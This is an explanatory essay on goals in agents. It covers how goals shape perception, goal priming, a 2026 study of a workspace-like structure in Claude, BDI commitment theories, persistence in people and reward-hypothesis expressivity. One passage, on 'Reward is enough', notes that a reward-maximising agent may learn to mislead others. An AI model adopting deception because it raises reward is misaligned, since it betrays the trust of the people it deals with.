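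A goal might also act earlier, by changing how the brain represents an image. Molinaro and Collins (2023) review several such experiments in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*. In one, monkeys looked at moving coloured dots and judged either their main direction or their main colour, depending on a cue. The dots were the same for both tasks, but activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex depended on the task.

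In another experiment, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Their brain responses reflected both what each object was and how useful it was for the current goal. Molinaro and Collins also cite evidence that goals affect brain areas that handle the early stages of vision.

What people want to see can also affect what they see. In one study, people looked at pictures in which a face and a landscape overlapped, and judged which was stronger. The researchers paid them for accuracy, plus a bonus whenever the correct answer was, for example, "face", regardless of what they answered. The bonus therefore gave people no financial reason to favour "face", but they still did, and their patterns of brain activity were biased in the same direction.

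The brain recordings make it unlikely that these people only slanted their answers, although wanting an answer could affect both how they saw the picture and how they chose between the keys. An older study had no such recordings. Students from Dartmouth and Princeton watched the same football game, and each group thought its own team had committed fewer fouls. They may have seen different things, remembered different things or just answered out of loyalty.

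None of these experiments tested whether people became aware of something they would otherwise have missed. The monkeys could presumably see the dots' colour while judging their movement. The results show that goals shape the information that competes for access, which may or may not change what gains access.

### Can goals work without awareness?

Goals help determine what becomes conscious, but John Bargh and his colleagues argue that goals themselves often influence behavior without becoming conscious. In *Motivation*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe a student with an exam on Monday who comes home on Friday and passes a picture of her father, who has always been her model for doing well at school. Without thinking about it, she takes out her notebook and starts work.

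In Bargh's explanation, the auto-motive model, a goal is a mental representation that events in the world can activate, just as they can activate other representations. Someone who repeatedly pursues a goal in a certain situation may come to form it whenever that situation arises. Once active, the goal has much the same effects as one the person chose consciously. Bargh and colleagues add that unconscious motivation evolved first and that conscious goal pursuit uses its mechanisms.

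Huang and Bargh took this further in *The Selfish Goal* (2014), arguing that goals are the immediate causes of much human judgement and behaviour, and that an active goal can direct a person's attention and choices even when this harms their other interests. The title compares goals with genes, which can spread without benefiting the organism that carries them. On this view, a person's behaviour may look inconsistent because different goals control it at different times, and consciousness does not have to coordinate them.

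There is good support for the argument that agents can act on goals without being conscious of them. Many animals pursue goals flexibly without being able to report them. An agent that had to broadcast every goal before acting on it would also be very slow, and its workspace would have no room for anything else. Sloman's goal generators are consistent with this, because they create goals without deliberation.

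Much of the experimental evidence comes from goal priming, in which researchers expose people to words or pictures related to a goal and then measure their behaviour on a seemingly unrelated task. In a well-known 2001 experiment by Bargh and colleagues, people who first solved a word puzzle containing words such as "succeed" and "achieve" found more words in later puzzles than people whose first puzzle contained neutral words.

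The replication record is mixed. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), Harris and colleagues repeated two of the 2001 experiments and found no effect in either. In *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of how incidental words affect behaviour and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. If this is accurate, the average primed person would score higher than about 63 per cent of unprimed people. The effect was larger when the words related to a goal the person valued, as Bargh's theory predicts. But researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the true average may well be smaller. The average also doesn't show that any particular experiment is reliable.

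Even if the effect is reliable, it doesn't show what people were unaware of. They could read the words in the puzzle. They may also have known that they wanted to do well, and failed to notice only that the words had made them keener. To show that the goal itself was unconscious, researchers would need evidence that people could not report it while they were pursuing it. Asking them at the end of the session provides poor evidence because they may have forgotten by then, which is also a problem in studies of inattentional blindness.

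The more modest claim that a goal can keep guiding behaviour without awareness does not depend on priming. Someone driving home can take every correct turning while thinking about something else. The goal of getting home controls the driving without occupying the workspace, although the driver was conscious of it on setting out and could report it if asked. Global workspace theory predicts that routine activity can proceed without a broadcast, but that new combinations of steps will need one. If the road is closed, for example, the driver has to think about where they are going. The evidence is therefore much stronger for goals that continue without awareness than for goals that arise, direct complicated behaviour and finish without the person ever having access to them.

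### A workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reported a structure resembling a workspace in Claude, a family of language models made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. A language model processes text in a series of layers and produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each layer, a long list of numbers represents what the model has computed so far. The researchers wanted to find the parts of that list that the model could put into words.

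Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones:

J = average of ∂(final layer) / ∂(this layer)

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 passages of text to find what the model is generally disposed to say and discard effects peculiar to one passage. For each token in the model's vocabulary, this yields a direction in the list of numbers that makes up a layer's activity. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call the space of such small combinations the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

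The study tests whether instructions affect what enters the J-space. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared strongly in the J-space although the model never wrote it. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". A concept almost never appeared when the model had no instruction about it. It sometimes appeared when the model was told to ignore it, but much less often than when the model was told to think about it.

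Mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as effectively as asking the model to focus on it, so comparing "think about" with no instruction is weak evidence that the request to focus has its own effect. Comparing "think about" with "ignore" gives better evidence, because both instructions mention the concept.

The best test did not mention this. The model read a passage broken into lines of roughly equal length and did one of three things with it. In one example, the answer to a question about line length was 46.

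| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Effect of swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | The line still breaks in the same place |
| Say how long the lines are | At 20 positions | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | The answer changes from F to S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. All three tasks require the line length, including continuing the passage, where the model breaks the line at about the right point. But the length enters the J-space only when the model has to report it or reason with it. The lens detects things the model is disposed to say, so finding a number there just before the model states one is unsurprising. The first-letter task is more informative because the model never states the number.

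Dehaene and Naccache describe a related experiment, prompted by their suggestions, on avoiding a word. A passage implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Holding the word in the workspace seems to help the model suppress it, much as a person has to remember what they are not supposed to mention.

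These findings resemble the effect of a task on conscious access in humans, with the advantage that the researchers could change the workspace's contents and watch the answer change. They do not know what causes a representation to enter the workspace, so they cannot say whether the task biases a competition, supplies a template or does something else. The task also came from the user's prompt, and an instruction in a prompt is not yet a goal in the narrow sense, which has to be a state inside the model.

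There is some evidence of competition in the model's workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the mixture, but a little over a third of the way through, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. The workspace holds more than a person's. About 25 of the directions are typically active at once, although many overlap in meaning, and Dehaene and Naccache estimate that they represent around six distinct ideas. The workspace also lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain, because information passes through the layers in one direction for each token.

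Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. They found that suppressing the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when the model described the feelings of an imaginary person waiting for bad news, so the effect concerns how the model writes about experience in general and gives no reason to think its descriptions of itself are accurate.

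Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information is "nothing more, nothing less" than having it enter a global workspace, and that a machine could therefore be conscious. They find many of the ingredients in Claude but urge caution, because it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and probably no sense of a continuing self. They helped create the theory they use to assess Claude, and Anthropic invited their commentary, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

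Someone who believes that experience requires a living brain, or loops of activity like those in the cortex, could accept all these measurements and still deny that Claude feels anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside review of the work, concludes that it does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The experiments provide evidence about access, but the theories already disagreed about whether access is enough for experience.

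## Provisional commitment: adopting, keeping and dropping goals

Once an agent adopts a goal, it has to decide how firmly to hold it. If the nursemaid spent 50 seconds of every minute reviewing all its goals, a rescue that needed six minutes of its guidance would take 36 minutes. If it never reviewed them, it would keep sending nannies to a baby that had already died. Most designs aim for provisional commitment, in which the agent keeps a goal without constantly reconsidering it but can drop it for good reason. Designers then have to specify what counts as a good reason and how often the agent should check for one.

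### Intentions as settled plans

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman developed the most influential account of commitment. He described an intention as a partial plan that an agent has committed to carrying out, and argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone can want to see a film and finish a report tonight, but should not intend to do both if there is time for only one. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs based on this account.

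An intention limits what the agent has to think about. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, describes Bratman's "filter of admissibility", which lets the agent consider only options compatible with what it already intends. Suppose the nursemaid has three free nannies and four jobs. There are 24 ways to give each nanny a different job, but only six remain once the nursemaid has decided that nanny C will rescue the baby in the ditch.

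This would save little if the nursemaid kept asking whether to send C at all, so intentions also resist reconsideration. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) explains this resistance as needing more evidence to reopen an intention than to form it. The plan can still be partial. The nursemaid can commit to the rescue now and choose the route back later, so it wastes less planning if the situation changes.

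Leask illustrates rational changes of intention with a Mars rover that is collecting rocks and taking them to a bin:

- The rover notices an interesting new rock. It checks that it has room for the rock alongside those it already intends to collect, and adopts the intention of collecting it.
- The rock turns out to be the tip of an enormous boulder. The rover abandons the intention because it cannot succeed.
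- At the bin, the rover's wheels slip and a rock falls in by accident. The rover drops the intention of depositing that rock, because the rock is already where it should be.
- Another rock falls on the ground. The rover's plan has failed but its goal is still achievable, so it keeps the goal and changes the plan.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They defined a persistent goal in a logic of beliefs, goals and time:

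P-GOAL(p) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

Here p is a state of affairs, such as the baby being safe. BEL marks what the agent believes, and GOAL marks what it has chosen. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(A, B) means that B cannot happen unless A has happened first. In the baby example, the agent believes that the baby is not safe, has the goal that it will be, and will not give up this goal until it believes either that the baby is safe or that it never will be.

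The agent can therefore drop the goal for only two reasons:

- *It believes that it has succeeded.* A belief that it is going to succeed is not enough. Otherwise the nursemaid might reason that the baby will be safe because C is on the way, conclude that there is no need for a rescue, and call C back. Researchers call this the Little Nell problem, after a story by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about a hero who reasons in this way about a woman tied to a railway track.
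- *It believes that success is permanently impossible.* If the infirmary is full, the nursemaid must keep the goal of getting a baby treated, because a place may become free.

These conditions are too strict for many goals. Suppose the nursemaid is making space in Area 1 for new babies, and the administrator then cancels their arrival. Making space is still possible, so the nursemaid would have to carry on. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined a relativised version, which ties the goal to a further condition q, such as new babies being on their way. The agent may then drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false.

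*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) describes the computer scientist Munindar Singh's criticisms of Cohen and Levesque's theory of intention. The theory models an intention to act as a kind of persistent goal, which an agent can have only for something it believes is not yet the case. Singh objects that an agent that has just done something therefore cannot intend to do it again immediately. He also criticises a theorem that an agent's persistent goals will eventually come about under certain conditions, because the conditions do not require the agent to try. The definition of a persistent goal covers only not giving the goal up, so an agent could have a persistent goal of rescuing someone without carrying out the rescue. Creel's revised theory also requires the agent to expect to achieve the goal.

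### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, which makes it possible to define different strategies for keeping an intention. Its logic represents the future as a branching tree, in which "optional" means true on at least one branch and ◇p means that p is eventually true.

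| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that it has succeeded | BEL(p) |
| Single-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) |
| Open-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) |

Suppose the nursemaid intends to save a baby in a ditch and sends nanny C, which is four minutes away, but the baby dies after one minute. The nursemaid's next action depends on its strategy and on what it learns, so the table also includes a case in which the baby lives.

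| What the nursemaid learns after two minutes | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The baby is dead | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The baby is alive, but its care is now another nursery's job | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |

If nobody reports the death, C keeps going under every strategy, because the strategies depend on what the nursemaid believes. They specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should check whether it still has a reason to continue.

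Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that its intentions are possible. A blind nursemaid that follows this rule cannot accept that the baby is dead while it keeps its intention, so it has to disbelieve the report. They further assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and they prove that a blind agent will therefore eventually believe it has succeeded, which would be false in the nursemaid's case because the baby is dead.

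Rao and Georgeff concede that this theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, a weakness like the one Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory. They then prove a more useful result about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends to do and keeps its beliefs throughout. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded.

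They compare single-minded commitment with Cohen and Levesque's original persistent goal, but the two can differ when the agent is unsure. Suppose the nursemaid thinks the baby may be dead. It does not believe a rescue is impossible, so under Cohen and Levesque's definition it continues. But it no longer believes a rescue is possible either, so a single-minded nursemaid gives up. Calling off a rescue because of a slight doubt would be a serious mistake, and avoiding it requires estimating how likely success is.

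Rao and Georgeff suggest that an agent can also mix strategies, being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a nursemaid could decide that a baby no longer needs treatment. But while it still wanted the baby treated, it would keep to its chosen route to the infirmary as long as it believed the route was open.

Their logic also allows an agent to intend an action without intending its side effects. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. If the patient did intend the pain, feeling nothing would leave that intention unfulfilled, and the patient might look for another way to be hurt.

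### The goal life cycle

These theories mostly treat an agent as either having an intention or not having it. A working agent also needs to put goals on hold. Harland and colleagues (2014) give each goal a state and specify operations that change it. In the nursery, the life of one goal might go like this:

| Event | Operation | What the nursemaid does |
|---|---|---|
| A nanny reports a baby with a low battery | Adopt | Takes on the goal of recharging the baby and chooses a plan |
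| Another baby falls into a ditch | Suspend | Stops work on the recharge but keeps a record of it |
| The rescue is over | Resume | Checks that the old plan still works, then continues |
| Somebody else recharges the baby | Drop | Removes the goal |
| The recharge point breaks while a nanny is carrying the baby there | Abort | Ends the attempt and has the nanny put the baby down somewhere safe |

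When a new goal interrupts the nursemaid's thinking, it may suspend an old goal, or it may consider the new one and return to the old one at once. An agent can also lose a goal without deciding to, as agents built on language models sometimes do.

An achievement goal, such as getting a baby to the infirmary, ends when the agent reaches a certain state. A maintenance goal, such as keeping every nanny's battery above 20 per cent, has no end point, so the agent keeps monitoring the condition and acts to restore it whenever it stops holding. An agent that dropped every goal on success would drop this one immediately, because the batteries start out full.

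Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, propose that an agent estimate how complete each goal is from the resources it has consumed and the effects it has achieved. Most BDI agents treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. With an estimate, the nursemaid could finish a rescue that was nine-tenths done before turning to a new problem. It could also predict that a long trip would take a nanny's battery below 20 per cent, and suspend the trip before that happened.

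### Choosing among possible futures

The 2014 life cycle describes what an agent can do with its goals, but Leask, Alechina and Logan point out in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* that it relies on an unspecified deliberation function to choose when to suspend or drop a goal. Their alternative, GROVE (Goals Reified Over Valid Executions), makes this choice by comparing possible futures.

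Suppose a nanny has two jobs: fetching a baby from the ditch and delivering it to safety, and collecting a baby with a low battery and docking it at the recharge point. Each job has two steps, so there are six ways to combine them while keeping each job in order. The nanny can carry only one baby at a time, so it has to finish one job before starting the other, and only two of the six sequences are possible. GROVE selects the preferred sequence among those the agent believes are possible, and the nanny takes the first step of that sequence. The agent then updates its beliefs and goals and works out the possible futures again, given what it has already done.

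If the nanny fetches the baby from the ditch, only one of the two sequences remains possible, and the agent is in effect committed to delivering that baby first. GROVE has no separate rule for making commitments. The agent becomes more committed as its actions rule out alternatives, and it may not be committed to any particular set of goals until it has acted. If the baby in the ditch dies before the nanny arrives, sequences that include the rescue are no longer possible, and the agent turns to recharging.

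Leask and colleagues prove that every course of action GROVE allows is also possible under the 2014 life cycle, so GROVE is a stricter account of rational behaviour. But the developer has to supply GROVE's ranking of possible futures, so GROVE still leaves part of the deliberation unspecified.

GROVE also brings back the problem that Bratman's intentions were meant to solve, because the agent reconsiders its possible futures at every step. Two ten-step plans can interleave in 184,756 ways. Leask's thesis therefore adds a bounded version that examines only a sample of these futures, and states conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational course of action.

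### How often to reconsider

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette designed for testing how an agent should manage its own reasoning (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). The agent moves around a grid and earns points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear while it plans and moves, at a rate the experimenters can change.

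A bold agent in these experiments carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff measured the share of available points each agent earned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans they rarely changed. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they abandoned holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones.

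A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the nursemaid has 100 jobs that each take ten minutes, and some of them become pointless after five minutes of work. Checking whether a job is still worth doing takes 12 seconds. The nursemaid completes the same number of jobs whatever its policy, so the best policy is the one that takes the least time.

| Policy | Total time if 5 jobs become pointless | Total time if 60 jobs become pointless |
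|---|---|---|
| Never check | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Check after every minute of work | 1,170 minutes | 840 minutes |
| Check once, after five minutes | 995 minutes | 720 minutes |

Checking every minute is faster than never checking only if more than a third of the jobs become pointless. If each check took a full minute, checking that often would never be faster. In both cases the best policy is to check once, when jobs become pointless, but the agent must know when that happens. An ideal agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its mind, but it usually cannot know this without reconsidering.

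Kinny and Georgeff's experiments are good evidence that no fixed level of commitment is best in every environment. They do not show what level suits a robot or a person, because the experimenters chose how much thinking and wasted effort would lower an agent's score in Tileworld.

### How people hold on to goals

People often keep pursuing a goal after a better option appears. In *Intention beyond desire* (2023), Cheng and colleagues asked people to steer through a grid towards either of two equally desirable destinations. Sometimes the game unexpectedly pushed a player off course, so the other destination became the better choice. A program that maximised expected reward would switch, but people tended to persist with their original destination. They also avoided paths that kept both destinations open, and so committed to one early.

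The best-known explanation for persistence is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because they have already invested time or money. Holton and colleagues argue that this effect cannot fully explain persistence. They describe a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to stick with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

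In another study they review, people worked towards a goal while receiving information about its value and the value of the alternatives. As they made progress, they increasingly ignored the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. People who were more committed were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This fits the evidence that goals affect what people notice.

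An agent could save effort in the same way by comparing its current goal with a stored standard, such as its usual rate of progress, rather than with every other goal. It would look at the alternatives only if the goal fell short. Animals seem to do something similar when they leave a patch of food because it yields less than the average for the area. An agent using this method would quickly notice that a rescue was failing, but it might miss an excellent new opportunity.

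In *Building agency*, a doctoral thesis defended in May 2026, Aenugu (2027) used a card game to study persistence. Players collected cat, hat and car tokens and earned ten points for each complete set of seven. An incomplete set earned nothing, but players could switch between sets without penalty and keep their tokens, which reduced the influence of sunk costs. The odds of getting a token changed after each block of 30 rounds. In one kind of block, for example, choosing the best set yielded a token 80 per cent of the time, and choosing either of the others did so 20 per cent of the time.

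Persisting can be the right choice in this game. Suppose a player has two cat tokens, and cats are now the best set. The player needs five more, which should take about 6.25 rounds at 80 per cent. If the player also has six hat tokens, finishing the hats is faster, because the last one should take five rounds at 20 per cent. With only five hat tokens, finishing the set should take ten rounds, so the player should switch to cats.

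Aenugu compared people with a program that looked ahead in this way and gave more weight to points that would arrive sooner. In about 40 per cent of rounds, the program did not choose the set with the most tokens. In those rounds, people chose the set with the most tokens more often than they chose the program's set. They also completed fewer sets overall than the program.

Aenugu explains this with goal momentum, which in its simplest form is the progress a person has made multiplied by the speed of that progress. Five hat tokens at a rate of 0.2 give a momentum of 1, and two cat tokens at 0.8 give 1.6, which favours the switch to cats. But people need time to learn that the odds have changed. If a player still estimates the rates at 0.6 for hats and 0.3 for cats, the hats have a momentum of 3 and the cats 0.6, so the player persists with hats. Aenugu reports that momentum fits people's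 choices better than the other explanations tested, and suggests that it may be a way to estimate, with little computation, how soon a goal will be finished.

These experiments show that people do not maximise the points on offer, but they might be maximising something else, such as points minus mental effort. A modeller can also reproduce persistence by adding a bonus to the reward for continuing with the chosen goal. The reward formula then needs that goal as an input, because the same action would earn the bonus for one person and not for another who had chosen a different goal.

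Persistence also has drawbacks outside the laboratory. Holton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that linked the ability to let go of goals with better wellbeing in the general population. But among people at risk of depression, letting go was associated with more depressive symptoms, possibly because depression makes people give up too readily.

### Would an unbounded agent need to commit?

A sceptic can argue that commitment is only a way to save computation. An agent that could think instantly and without using any resources would work out the best action at every moment. It would continue a rescue for as long as that was best and stop as soon as it was not, so resisting reconsideration could only make it do worse.

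Limited computation does explain much of what commitment does. A nursemaid with unlimited computation would not need to reduce 24 options to six, and would lose nothing by following the cautious policy in Tileworld. Holton and colleagues suggest that concrete goals stand in for values that are hard to calculate with, and this also depends largely on limited computation. In their example, from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people play a game for the exercise and the company but try to win once it starts. Aiming to score is easier than working out which kick will do most for their health and friendships.

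One reply is that other agents need to rely on what an agent will do. In Holton and colleagues' example, someone who has decided to make lasagne can ask a housemate to buy the pasta, and changing the plan would waste the housemate's trip. The sceptic can answer that an unbounded agent would include the wasted trip and any damage to its reputation in its calculation, and would make the lasagne because that was still the best thing to do.

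That answer fails when an agent can gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose one nursery can lend another a nanny today, and the second can return the favour tomorrow. Lending loses a nursery 1 point and borrowing gains it 3, so each would gain 2 if both lent. But by tomorrow the second nursery will already have had its help, and lending would only lose it a point. If the nurseries will never deal with each other again, and each cares only about its own points, an unbounded nursemaid that reconsiders tomorrow will refuse. The first nursery can predict this, so it will not lend today, and both gain nothing. A nursemaid that could bind itself to lending, and show that it had done so, would do better. Faster thinking does not help, because the other nursery can still predict what the nursemaid will decide.

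Self-control is another reason for commitment. Preferences can reverse as a reward comes close, as when someone plans to save a bonus but spends it. Thinking faster when the bonus arrives would only help that person work out how to satisfy their preference at that moment. Philosophers call it rational non-reconsideration when someone keeps to an earlier decision because they expect to judge worse later.

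The evidence that goals suppress temptation in this way is thin. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball". This is a goal-priming experiment, and such experiments have a mixed replication record. The argument does not depend on that study, but it does assume that the agent's preferences change in this way. An unbounded agent with stable preferences would not need to protect itself from temptation.

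So the sceptic is right about an agent that has unlimited computation, has stable preferences and never needs others to trust it. If any one of these conditions fails, commitment can be useful. The nursemaid works alone and has no temptations, so it needs commitment mainly because the babies keep moving while it thinks.

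## What a reward signal can and cannot express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in its usual form in 2004. He proposed that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

Whether some reward function would favour the behaviour a designer wants is a separate question from whether an agent trained on that reward still needs internal goals, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a reward of one point per healthy baby might favour the right conduct from the nursemaid, but the trained nursemaid might still have to remember that it is looking for a missing baby.

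### The case that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument for reward. It proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton's hypothesis concerns the goals that a number can represent, whereas this proposal concerns the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing any one of those goals.

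The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is for being less hungry. To get much of that reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. The squirrel doesn't need a separate objective for memory or deception, because these abilities increase its reward in a rich enough environment. A different reward, such as one for surviving longer, would require many of the same abilities.

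Silver and colleagues also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all these skills as an integrated whole from the single reward, and found new opening sequences.

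The argument explains why an agent has its abilities and why they work together, which a list of separate objectives does not. It also accounts for limited resources, since Silver and colleagues assume an agent with bounded memory in a world that keeps changing, where a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run.

"Reward Is Enough" deliberately leaves open what is inside the agent. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game and a procedure for searching ahead, as well as a reward. "Enough" therefore means that the agent needs no objective besides reward, though it can still have goals inside it. Slides for a 2025 reinforcement-learning course at McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as a single, overarching statement of the problem.

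### When does a reward express a goal?

A reward can always express a goal if the goal is to follow one fixed policy, meaning a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a reward by giving the agent +1 when it takes the action the policy would take and −1 otherwise. This construction has almost no practical use, because the designer must already know the right action in every state.

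The recipe can also score a harmful policy above a harmless one. Suppose one nursemaid follows the desired policy for 99 steps out of 100 but sends a baby into a ditch on the remaining step, while another takes ten harmless detours. The first scores 98 and the second 80. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly. They therefore treat a task as a ranking of all policies.

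Most of the theory concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step. A Markov reward can give a point for each baby that is healthy now, but it can give a point for each baby that has been healthy all week only if the agent's current state includes a record of the week.

### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because actions can have uncertain results, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions.

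*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can neither rank a swim against a dinner nor call them equally good fails this condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas and warns that accepting it rules out such incomparable goals.

*Transitivity.* This excludes circular preferences, such as those of the nursemaid that kept switching between three babies.

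*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. A limit on average harm can violate this requirement. For example, the nursemaid might want as many recharges as possible, provided that the expected number of injuries is at most 1.

| Option | Expected recharges | Expected injuries | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
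| Plan A | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Plan B | 6 | 2 | No |
| Even chance of A or doing nothing | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or doing nothing | 3 | 1 | Yes |

If doing nothing brings no recharges and no injuries, the nursemaid prefers A to B but prefers the gamble containing B to the gamble containing A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show why the reward hypothesis does not cover constrained problems of this kind.

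Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A nursemaid that puts any reduction in the risk of death ahead of any number of recharges fails this condition. Suppose A is a day with no deaths and one recharge, B is a day with no deaths and no recharges, and C is a day with a death. Any gamble with the slightest chance of C is worse than B, and A on its own is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B.

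These four classic conditions, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee that a utility function can represent the preferences. They are already enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the utility of the history so far. If that utility starts at 0 and goes to 3, then 5, then 4, the rewards are 3, 2 and −1, which add up to the final 4. However, computing such a reward may require a complete memory of the history.

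*Temporal indifference.* The last condition is the new one, and it removes the need for that memory. Write t·A for a step t followed by the history A, and u for utility. Then, for any t, A and B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Adding the same step to the start of two histories can therefore shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but cannot reverse it. Someone who prefers cake to salad, but prefers salad after just eating cake, violates this condition.

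When all five hold, the utility of any history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest, which is how reinforcement learning adds up reward. The result identifies which goals Sutton's hypothesis is true of, but neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

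Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing a person's goal from how well they pursue it. Someone can make circular choices without having circular goals. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't justify assuming that preferences are complete, because a person who can't rank justice against mercy may not be making a mistake.

### Two areas and two activities

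In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of particular courses of events, and they found inexpressible tasks of all three types.

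Their two-state example can be set in a nursery. A nanny alternates between Area 1 and Area 2, regardless of what it does in each. In either area it can play music or tell a story. Alice wants the two areas to get different activities, but she doesn't mind which area gets which. Let m₁ and s₁ be the rewards for music and a story in Area 1, and m₂ and s₂ the rewards in Area 2.

| Area 1 | Area 2 | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
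|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Story | Yes | m₁ + s₂ |
| Story | Music | Yes | s₁ + m₂ |
| Music | Music | No | m₁ + m₂ |
| Story | Story | No | s₁ + s₂ |

Alice needs both acceptable policies to be optimal. One plays music in Area 1 and tells a story in Area 2, and the other does the reverse. If both are optimal, then music and a story must each be a best action in both areas. Any combination of best actions is also optimal, so playing music in both areas and telling stories in both areas become optimal too.

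Alice still fails if she lets the acceptable policies earn slightly different amounts. The two acceptable totals add up to m₁ + s₁ + m₂ + s₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies earn 5 and 6, the unacceptable ones also total 11, so at least one of them earns 5.5 or more, which is more than the acceptable policy that earns 5. Discounting does not help, since it only multiplies the rewards in each area by a fixed factor.

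That workaround succeeds for a slightly different task. If Alice wanted music in at least one area, she could give a reward of 1 for music and 0 for a story. The total rewards would be 2, 1 and 1 for the three acceptable policies and 0 for the unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues show that no reward could make the three acceptable totals exactly equal and still keep the unacceptable one below them.

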